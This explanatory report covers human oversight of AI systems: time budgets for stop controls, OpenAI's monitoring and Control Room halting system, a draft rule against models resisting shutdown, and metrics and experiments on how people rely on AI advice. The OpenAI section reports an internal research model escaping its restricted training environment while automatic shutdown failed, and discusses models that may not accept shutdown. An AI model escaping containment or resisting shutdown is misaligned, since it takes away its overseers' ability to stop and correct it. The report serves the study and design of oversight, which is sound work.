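Many faults cause harm repeatedly, so a late stop can still prevent some of it. If the system sends ten wrong letters a second, 750 go out during the 75 seconds. The stop comes too late for the people who receive them, but if the run was going to be 20,000 letters, it prevents the other 19,250. For this kind of harm, the amount of damage the office must be able to repair is the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the response time.

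The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 appears to follow a similar logic. In DIN's table of contents, the reaction timeframe comes directly after the identification of risk scenarios and before the selection of measures. This order suggests that a provider would work out how much time each scenario allows and then choose a measure that fits. The next heading covers the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, which seems to apply to the 60-second payment.

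### OpenAI's halting system

OpenAI has published figures for several parts of its time budget. The figures cover models in its research systems, where the people who depend on the output are mostly OpenAI's own researchers.

In August 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents had breached another company, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the matter looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI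 expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Under these rules, doubt leads to a pause, which is a sensible default where a pause mainly wastes money and research time. But the two periods add up to an hour, and the first starts only when the monitoring system flags the activity, so any time the model spends unnoticed adds to the delay. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the human decision and the time it takes.

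The arrangement was tested on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of its restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, well inside the August target, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, so faster detection would have made little difference.

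In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that a job halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop or pause it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

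OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes stop controls part of a wider scheme that runs from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one part of the scheme in which a training job stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

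Control Room resembles a category 0 stop because it cuts off the model output the agent needs to choose its next action. It does not depend on the model's cooperation. But halting the output does not necessarily stop what the model has already set in motion. A script that the agent has already started, for example, needs no further output and could run to the end unless something else stopped it.

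If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, jobs cannot get any output until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where an interrupted job can usually wait. In the benefits office, the same rule would stop people's payments whenever the stop control had a fault. The office would want to keep paying existing awards and have only new refusals and reductions fail closed. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have their own procedures for taking a model down.

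### Microsoft's draft shutdown rule

Control Room acts on a model from outside, while Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* proposes how the company's in-house models should behave. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft, published in September 2026, bars these models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. This rule responds to the concern that a capable system might act to keep itself running. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft will guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

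A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, and a controlled stop needs some cooperation while the agent finishes its current step. But people most need a stop control when a system is not behaving as intended, and such a system may not accept shutdown. Engineers should therefore calculate halting time on the assumption that the model will not help. Similarly, the emergency stop on a press has to work when the press's ordinary program has failed.

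### What a test has to establish

On 20 September, OpenAI's alert worked but its automatic shutdown failed. A test that ended when a person acknowledged the alert would have missed this fault, so a useful test has to cover the whole sequence until the system reaches the safe state.

In the benefits office, a test of the stop control should start with the person on duty, using her own account. An engineer with full access may find the control in two seconds, while the caseworker may discover that only administrators can see it or that her login has expired. If the system processes claims on Saturdays, someone has to be able to reach the control on Saturdays and have the authority to use it without first calling a director.

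Someone outside the organisation can also have the authority to order a stop. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. It was still in committee when The Next Web reported on it in early September. Because the secretary would need time to decide and the company would then need time to halt the model, such an order could help with a danger that lasts for days but hardly with one that lasts for seconds.

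The tester should also press the button when the system is busiest, because a stop command that shares a queue with the claims may wait behind a thousand of them at the end of the month, even if it arrives promptly on a quiet morning. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and a smaller organisation can work toward the same goal by giving the stop command its own route.

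A dashboard that shows "stopped" is weak evidence that every component has halted, because it may track only the main agent. Counting what reaches the outside world, such as letters at the printer and payment files at the bank, is a better test. The tester has to keep counting long enough to catch programs that restart and scheduled overnight tasks. Then the office should release the stop and check that nothing goes out until a person allows it.

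To test for a safe state, the office has to stop the agent at different moments. In the change of circumstances above, a stop before the first step leaves the old award in place, and a stop after the last step leaves the joint award and the letter. The dangerous stops are those between steps, and a single trial may well miss them. After each trial, the tester compares the claimant's records with the outcomes the office has defined as acceptable.

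Showing that a stop control is reliable takes many trials. A control that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty trials in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive successes. Engineers can automate that many trials of the software, but a caseworker can take part in only a few drills. Any estimate of her decision time will rest on those drills, and she will probably react faster than usual if she knows that one is coming.

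Choosing where to run these trials is difficult. The office can stop a test copy of the system hundreds of times without harming anyone, but the copy isn't connected to a real bank or printer. A live test includes both but may delay someone's money. The office could run most trials on the copy and a few on the live system at night, though the night trials would show little about how the stop works when the system is busy.

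Responsibility for the tests is also split between the provider and the office. The draft standard groups the move to a safe state with the functional requirements for intervention, which suggests the drafters see it largely as a function the provider builds. The provider can test whether its agents halt and whether its database is consistent afterwards. Only the office can test whether the bank still pays existing awards and whether enough caseworkers are available to take over the new claims. The office would have to test again after connecting the agent to another service, or after changing a setting that removes approval prompts, because actions that used to wait for approval would then have to fit within the time budget.

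## How override and reliance are measured

A tester can see whether a stop control has halted a system. It is harder to tell whether a caseworker reviews recommendations well, because a count of her overrides includes both the errors she corrected and the correct recommendations she wrongly rejected. Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two caseworkers, A and B, each review them all and override 60.

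| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 50 | 30 | 3 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 30 | 57 |
| Detection rate (H) | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| False rejection rate (F) | 0.032 | 0.06 |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. An office that recorded only overrides would see the same 6% override rate for both caseworkers. But B rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so she would have done as well by choosing 60 files to reject at random. The detection rate is also inadequate on its own, since a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100%.

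### Sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, treating errors in the system's output as the signals to be detected. The theory separates sensitivity (how well the overseer can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive).

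In the usual model, every recommendation arouses some suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Suspicion in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The caseworker rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance from her threshold to the midpoint between the peaks.

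Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but H and F are enough to calculate both quantities. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, namely the point below which that share of the curve lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the threshold lies k standard deviations above the peak for correct outputs, then z(F) = −k. The peak for wrong outputs lies d′ higher, so z(H) = d′ − k. Solving for d′ and c gives

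d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For A, z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) about −1.86, so d′ ≈ 2.1 and c ≈ 0.8. For B, both values are about −1.55, so d′ = 0 and c ≈ 1.55. A d′ of 0 means that B cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. A positive c means that a caseworker accepts a larger share of the wrong recommendations than she rejects of the correct ones. A accepts 40% of the wrong recommendations and rejects about 3% of the correct ones, while B accepts 94% and rejects 6%.

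Suppose the office warns B about automation bias, and she starts rejecting 12% of everything. She catches six errors instead of three, which doubles her detection rate, but she also rejects 114 correct recommendations, and d′ is still 0. The warning has only lowered her threshold for rejecting a recommendation. Better access to the claimant's documents might raise d′, and an office that measured both d′ and the threshold could tell which one had changed.

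A system's design can also move the threshold while accuracy stays the same, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* when they gave people different kinds of AI help with word puzzles. They regard such a shift as a hidden bias and want designs that keep people's standard of evidence stable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives a reason to be careful with that advice, because a person using an informative system should demand less evidence for a conclusion the system supports and more for one it does not. An evaluator could therefore calculate the threshold separately for claims the system recommends paying and claims it recommends refusing, to see whether the caseworker responds to the advice or has become less strict with all claims. In both works the signal is a feature of the case, whereas for Langer and colleagues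 it is a mistake by the system, so values of c from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

When there are few errors to find, a caseworker may well catch all of them or none, and z is infinite for a rate of 1 or 0. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of people who check AI-assisted work, adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Someone who catches five errors out of five then has a detection rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92. The correction makes z calculable but adds no information, so five errors are still too few to judge anyone's detection rate with much confidence.

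The calculation also counts every error the overseer lets through as one she did not detect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring from the ability to intervene, and the two should be measured separately. A Polish employment adviser who spotted a wrong classification but whose manager forbade overrides would look just like B in the records. If advisers could mark a case as doubtful on a form, whatever they then did with it, the records would show the difference.

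### When overriding reduces errors

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. If every override flips the outcome, each rejected error removes one mistake and each rejected correct output adds one. Oversight then reduces the number of errors only when

H·p > F·(1 − p).

For A, both sides equal 0.03. She removes 30 errors and adds 30, so despite her skill the office still issues 50 wrong decisions. B removes three errors and adds 57, which raises the total from 50 to 104.

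A's threshold for rejecting outputs is too low. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* shows that, when all mistakes matter equally, she should reject an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With an error rate p of one in twenty, that ratio is 19, but her current threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 5. If she raised it to 19 and her d′ stayed the same, the model predicts that she would reject about 18 wrong recommendations and seven correct ones. Her detection rate would fall from 60% to 37%, but only 39 wrong decisions would go out. A manager who rewarded her for detecting more errors would encourage her to lower her threshold instead.

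*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same break-even condition in terms of overrides, which improve decisions only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. It also proves that a person who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones never improves, on average, on a system that is right more than half the time. Anyone whose override rate is more than twice the system's error rate must make decisions worse. In the example, a caseworker who overrode more than 100 recommendations would make decisions worse even if she caught all 50 errors.

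Small trials can hide this. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person who follows seven of the ten, chosen at random. The person's decisions have an 18% chance of being better than the system's.

The assumption that every override flips the outcome suits a yes-or-no decision. If A has to set the amount of an award, though, she may replace one wrong figure with another. If only 24 of her 30 corrections were right, she would leave the office with six more errors than the system alone. The assumption can also overstate the harm of overrides. If a rejection sends the file to a colleague who decides it properly, rejecting a correct recommendation takes extra time but doesn't lead to a wrong decision.

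Errors rarely cost the same, so each side of the condition needs a weight:

H·p × cost of a missed error > F·(1 − p) × cost of a false rejection.

Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and the office considers it three times as bad to leave an entitled family without money as to pay someone who is not entitled. A prevents 30 wrongful refusals and causes 30 wrongful payments, so she does far more good than harm. If all 1,000 are awards, she instead prevents 30 wrongful payments and leaves 30 entitled families without money, which does more harm than good under the same weighting. Her d′ is 2.1 in both cases. Somebody has to choose the weight, and a finance director and a claimant would probably choose different ones.

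B's random overrides would pass the weighted test only if a missed error counted more than 19 times as much as a false rejection. But with that weighting, rejecting everything would be even better, which suggests that the office shouldn't be using the system for those claims.

When one type of error matters more than the other, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest an F-score, a measure from machine learning that can give more weight to following wrong advice than to overriding correct advice. But the F-score counts each correct recommendation the person follows as a success, which obscures differences between overseers when the system is fairly accurate. With equal weights, A scores 0.97 and B 0.94, although A is a skilled overseer and B a useless one. It is clearer to state a weight for each type of error and add up the weighted errors.

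### Decisions before and after advice

Researchers cannot tell, even from A's full record, what she would have decided without the system. When she accepts a correct recommendation, she may have reached the same view from the documents. To find out, researchers ask people to decide a case, then show them the advice and let them revise their decision. Psychologists call this a judge–advisor system, in which the judge is the person who decides.

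*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its measures on the decisions a person makes before and after seeing the AI's advice. For example, a caseworker might decide whether each of 200 claimants is eligible, then see the system's recommendation on each and decide again.

| First decision | Recommendation | Final decision | Claims | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
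| Right | Right | Right | 140 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 16 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of claims on which the caseworker switched to the right answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the system was right. She did this on 24 of 40 such claims, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share on which she kept the right answer, out of those where she was right at first and the system was wrong. She did this on 7 of 10, or 70%. A caseworker who always followed the system would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 150 claims on which she and the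 system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on for those.

This choice has consequences. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used these measures or close relatives of them. Another ten used an older approach that looks only at the advice and the final decision, and counts every wrong recommendation the person ends up following as over-reliance. In the example, the older approach finds 13 cases of over-reliance and Schemmer and colleagues find three. The caseworker would have got the other ten wrong without any advice. (The remaining two experiments asked whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.)

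The three errors she could have recognised but missed are the better measure of whether the system misled her. But under the law, an overseer is meant to catch the system's errors, and she caught only seven out of 20. Relative self-reliance leaves out the ten errors she could not have recognised, where she was of no use as a safeguard. An evaluator of oversight should therefore report her 35% detection rate alongside her 70% self-reliance.

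Raees and Papangelis also found eight experiments that reported the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and eight that reported the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. This caseworker's agreement fraction is 88.5% and her switch fraction is 13.5%. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right, so neither measures whether she relied on it appropriately.

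Asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation can change their final decision, because they may stick to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real jobs don't include this step. When they reanalysed an earlier image-classification experiment, they found that people who had to answer first followed the system less and were less accurate. The EDPS recommends the step as a safeguard, so an office might have good reason to adopt it. But an office that shows caseworkers the recommendation from the start can't assume that results from a two-step test apply to them.

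One alternative is to separate the unaided and AI-assisted decisions in time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then repeat the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. The delay made the experts less likely to remember their first answers. However, their answers might have changed even without advice, and a comparison group that repeated the task unaided would show how often that happens.

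Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, and found a rate of about 7%. Comparing such figures requires knowing what each is a percentage of. For example, the caseworker's three cases of over-reliance are 30% of the claims where the system could have misled her, but 1.5% of all her claims.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When people estimate a number, they can follow advice partway. The standard measure is

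weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If the caseworker puts a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, the system estimates €1,400 and she settles on €1,100, the weight is 100/400, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if she overshoots it.

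How much weight a person should give the system's estimate depends on how good the system is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a formula for interpreting the weight she does give it. If she weights her own estimate and the system's by how precise she thinks each one is, a weight of w on the system's estimate means she treats it as w/(1 − w) times as precise as hers. At 0.25, she treats it as a third as precise. If past cases show that the system's estimates are more precise than hers, she is relying on it too little at that weight.

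The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. If the caseworker starts at €1,395, sees €1,400 and settles on €1,385, a change of only €10 produces a weight of −2. Many researchers set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can distort the average. They describe another formula, which divides the size of the person's change by that change plus the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction of the change. When the advice is €1,400, moving from €1,000 down to €900 gets almost the same score as moving up to €1,067.

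Averages also depend on whether they include people who did not revise their choice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports that in a pension experiment, the mean weight was 0.51 among people who revised their choice and 0.41 when the 77 people who changed nothing were counted as zeros. An office measuring how much a system influences its staff should include the zeros.

An average can even describe behaviour that never occurred. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. This difference matters for oversight because a caseworker who always moves 30% of the way towards the recommendation lets part of every error through, while one who adopts 30% of the recommendations may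 be choosing the right ones. Researchers can tell them apart by plotting the individual weights.

### Three baselines

The 200 claims also show why a study needs to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The caseworker alone was right on 150 claims (75%), the system alone on 180 (90%), and the two together on 171 (85.5%).

Her decisions are better with the system's advice than without it, but she adds nine wrong decisions compared with the system alone, so a study's result depends on which comparison it makes. An office choosing software for its staff needs the comparison with the person alone. The comparison with the AI alone is more important for judging human oversight, and more easily forgotten. It also takes little work, because an evaluator who knows the right answers only has to score the recommendations the system has already made. Measuring the person alone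 requires her to decide some claims without seeing the recommendation.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together perform better than either alone. Their participants, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, did not meet this standard. However, the result depends on the mix of cases. The AI was right about 86% of the time in general, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but it also made the AI alone much easier to beat than in ordinary use.

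*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a benchmark, the performance someone would reach by making the best possible use of both the person's prediction and the AI's recommendation. The caseworker and the system disagreed on 50 claims, and the system was right on 40 of those. With only the two answers to go on, the best rule is to follow the system every time, which gives 90% accuracy. To do better, she has to know something more, for example that she is unusually sure about a claim because she has seen the bank statement. If she chose the right side in every disagreement, accuracy would reach 95%, so her review can correct at most ten of the 200 claims. A director can weigh that benefit against her salary.

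Accuracy weights all errors equally, so a caseworker might lower the office's accuracy and still make its decisions less harmful, if the errors she removes are worse than those she adds. The same three comparisons work with errors weighted by harm in place of accuracy.

### Trust, gaze and response time

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, the willingness to depend on someone who could let you down, from reliance, the act of following the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a caseworker with two minutes per file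 may accept recommendations from a system she distrusts.

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. If caseworkers say they distrust a system but almost never override it, the office should look at their workload and at how managers react to overrides. But a high trust score doesn't show whether caseworkers would notice an error.

An eye tracker, which records where a person looks on a screen, can help distinguish the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. If the caseworker never looked at the bank statement that contradicted the recommendation, she failed to check. If she looked at it for ten seconds and still followed the recommendation, she may have deferred to the system against the evidence, misread the statement, or been thinking about something else. A log of which documents she opened is cheaper than an eye tracker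 and provides some of the same information.

Response times are useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real, such as four seconds for a ten-page file. Longer times are hard to interpret. A long review may mean careful reading, confusion or a phone call, and an experienced caseworker can settle an easy claim quickly and correctly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average and those who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

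### When there is no agreed right answer

Every measure of correctness above requires somebody to know which outputs were wrong. A senior caseworker can usually tell from the documents whether an output got a claimant's income wrong. It may be impossible to establish whether an output was unfair, because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out, fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Langer and colleagues conclude that anyone applying signal detection theory to unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

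The choice of fairness rule can greatly change an overseer's measured results. Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 shortlists and rejects 18 as unfair. Under a rule that allows selection rates down to 80% of the best group's, 20 of the lists are unfair and she has rejected 16 of them, a detection rate of 80%. Under a rule that requires equal rates, 35 are unfair and the same 18 rejections include 17 of them, a detection rate of 49%. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act seems to make overseers responsible for monitoring accuracy against what the provider expects, and they ask whether the provider's view of fairness would also bind the employer's overseer. Until that is settled, an evaluator can report results under each serious candidate rule. If the overseer does well under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter for the assessment.

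Researchers can also set the standard themselves. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught people a rule for when an employee deserves a pay rise, based on three performance scores, and then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Because the rule determined who deserved a rise, the researchers could calculate d′ and c. Participants flagged denied rises more readily than undeserved ones, mainly because they had a lower threshold for flagging them. A follow-up study traced this difference to participants' own ideas of a fair standard, which they still partly applied after training. A low score on such a test may therefore mean that an overseer missed the unfairness or that she disagreed with the rule.

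When judgements are made on a scale, an evaluator can measure their distance from a reference instead of counting errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* measures the distance between teachers' revised marks and an objective rating. This avoids a sharp line between right and wrong, but someone still has to justify the reference.

Some tests don't require the evaluator to know the correct decision. An evaluator can give the recruiter the same application twice, some weeks apart and under different names, and see whether her decision changes. She can also have several recruiters judge the same applications independently, with and without the system's ranking. If they agree much more often after seeing the ranking, it has influenced them, whether or not the ranking was fair. Greater agreement alone is a poor sign of the quality of their decisions, because recruiters who all defer to the same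 ranking will agree perfectly.

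## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice

Experiments can show how advice changes people's decisions, because the researchers decide who sees which advice, usually at random.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory AI from influencing who gets a job or a loan. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, followed by interviews and workshops.

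The applicants were real people, but the jobs and loans were simulated. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done from the applicant's characteristics. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians.

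Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice was an overall grade for each applicant, broken down by characteristic, so people with the generic AI could see plus signs next to "male". The researchers also told the people in this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

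Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and did not follow either very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

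The advice still changed which applicants were chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. A small influence from the AI can decide a choice between two similar applicants, and the two groups with AI advice made more than 11,000 choices in total.

The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. People who decided alone favoured German applicants, though when asked beforehand about their preferences, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Participants rated gender the least important of the six characteristics, so they may have yielded to the AI more readily on gender than on nationality.

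Because participants went against the generic AI so often, their choices probably favoured men less than the AI's own choices would have. But ignoring advice at random also reduces the effect of its bias, and the reduction here was not enough to prevent discrimination against women.

The pay scheme limits what the experiment shows about oversight. Participants earned more for picking applicants who performed well, and the generic models predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 91% accuracy against 84.5%). Participants therefore had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, and nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination. The results show that professionals do not reliably correct a biased AI on their own initiative, even after a warning. An office that trained and paid someone to look for discrimination might get a different result.

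The interviews, for which thirteen participants volunteered, suggest why the warning had so little effect. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. They were most willing to let an AI analyse data and least willing to let it judge an applicant's soft qualities, so they doubted the interview scores in the experiment.

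Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are. But these professionals seem to have lacked intentions that fit the role more than the authority to intervene, which are two of the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS repeats. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends setting clear rules on overriding, continuously monitoring outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

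### Fairer candidate lists at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a study of recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, an AI has first recommended 100 candidates, whom the recruiter can look through or skip. Over 27 months, recruiters looked through the recommendations for 37,070 vacancies and skipped them for 21,695.

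Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are under-represented.

| Who chose the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if recruiters had contacted its top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
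| Recruiters who looked through the recommendations | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates they found in their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

People working with the AI produced the fairest lists, though women were still under-represented. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations first improved their later searches.

However, recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed. The two sets of vacancies may therefore have differed from the start, and the AI's lists suggest that they did. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 on the vacancies where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 on all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. This gap of about 0.03 existed before recruiters did anything, and the gap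 between their final lists was 0.041. Much of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI could therefore come from the kinds of jobs involved. For example, an office with many vacancies for electricians would contact mostly men even if it treated each applicant fairly.

A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters chose from its list had a ratio of 0.791. This is better evidence that recruiters corrected some of the AI's bias. The ratio was also higher among candidates whose details recruiters had opened than among those they had only seen in the list, so closer attention may have helped.

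The JRC and Jobindex studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | JRC | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether people saw AI advice | Researchers | Recruiters, for each vacancy |
| Applicant's gender | Visible, and graded by the generic AI | Hidden, along with name and photo |
| Task | Choose one of two applicants | Compile a list from recommendations and a search |
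| Feedback | None | Replies from the people contacted |
| Length | 12 choices | 27 months of ordinary work |
| Bias of people without AI | Against men | Against women |

Hiding gender is the most plausible explanation. A Jobindex recruiter who preferred men could not act on that preference directly, while the JRC's generic AI presented being male as a point in an applicant's favour. Jobindex recruiters also had more room to correct the AI, because they could add candidates from the database if they found the recommended list too narrow. JRC participants could only choose between the two applicants on the screen. Neither study varied these features, so how much each one matters is unknown.

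The two studies also measure fairness differently. Gaudeul and colleagues compared applicants after adjusting for education, income and the other characteristics. Kaya and Bogers compared contacted candidates with everyone in the database, without adjusting for who was qualified for the job. A recruiter could therefore raise the Jobindex ratio by contacting more women for jobs that suit them, while still treating equally qualified men and women differently. The JRC experiment is stronger evidence of how AI advice affects discrimination, but the Jobindex study gives a better idea of what recruiters do at work.

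### Wrong advice in medicine

In medicine, researchers can often establish the right answer, for example from surgery or a panel of specialists. In one crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament on 200 knee scans, once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The clinicians made 290 mistakes with the AI, and the researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias. In those cases the AI was wrong, and the clinician agreed with it despite judging the same scan correctly in the unaided round.

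The 132 cases make up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI, but 1.7% of all 8,000 diagnoses. Few mistakes remained because the AI had helped clinicians avoid most of the roughly 1,000 they made without it. A more useful measure of oversight is how often clinicians accepted a wrong AI diagnosis that they could have recognised as wrong, which the published breakdown implies was about 24% of the time. Overall, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong.

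The AI may not have caused all 132 mistakes. In about 0.8% of all diagnoses, a clinician was wrong without the AI but right with it, even though its advice was wrong. The advice can hardly have caused that improvement, so clinicians' answers to difficult scans must vary from one session to the next. The same variation would turn some right answers into wrong ones. Even so, the clinicians underestimated the AI's influence. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed denied that it had misled them.

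*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists did not correct most of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120. In 93, their final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. But in 81 of these 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the advice might have changed a right answer into a wrong one in the other 12.

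The AI therefore did little harm in this trial, even though the pathologists were poor safeguards against its errors. This can happen when people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. Overall, the AI was a clear benefit, since pathologists using it changed 477 diagnoses from wrong to right.

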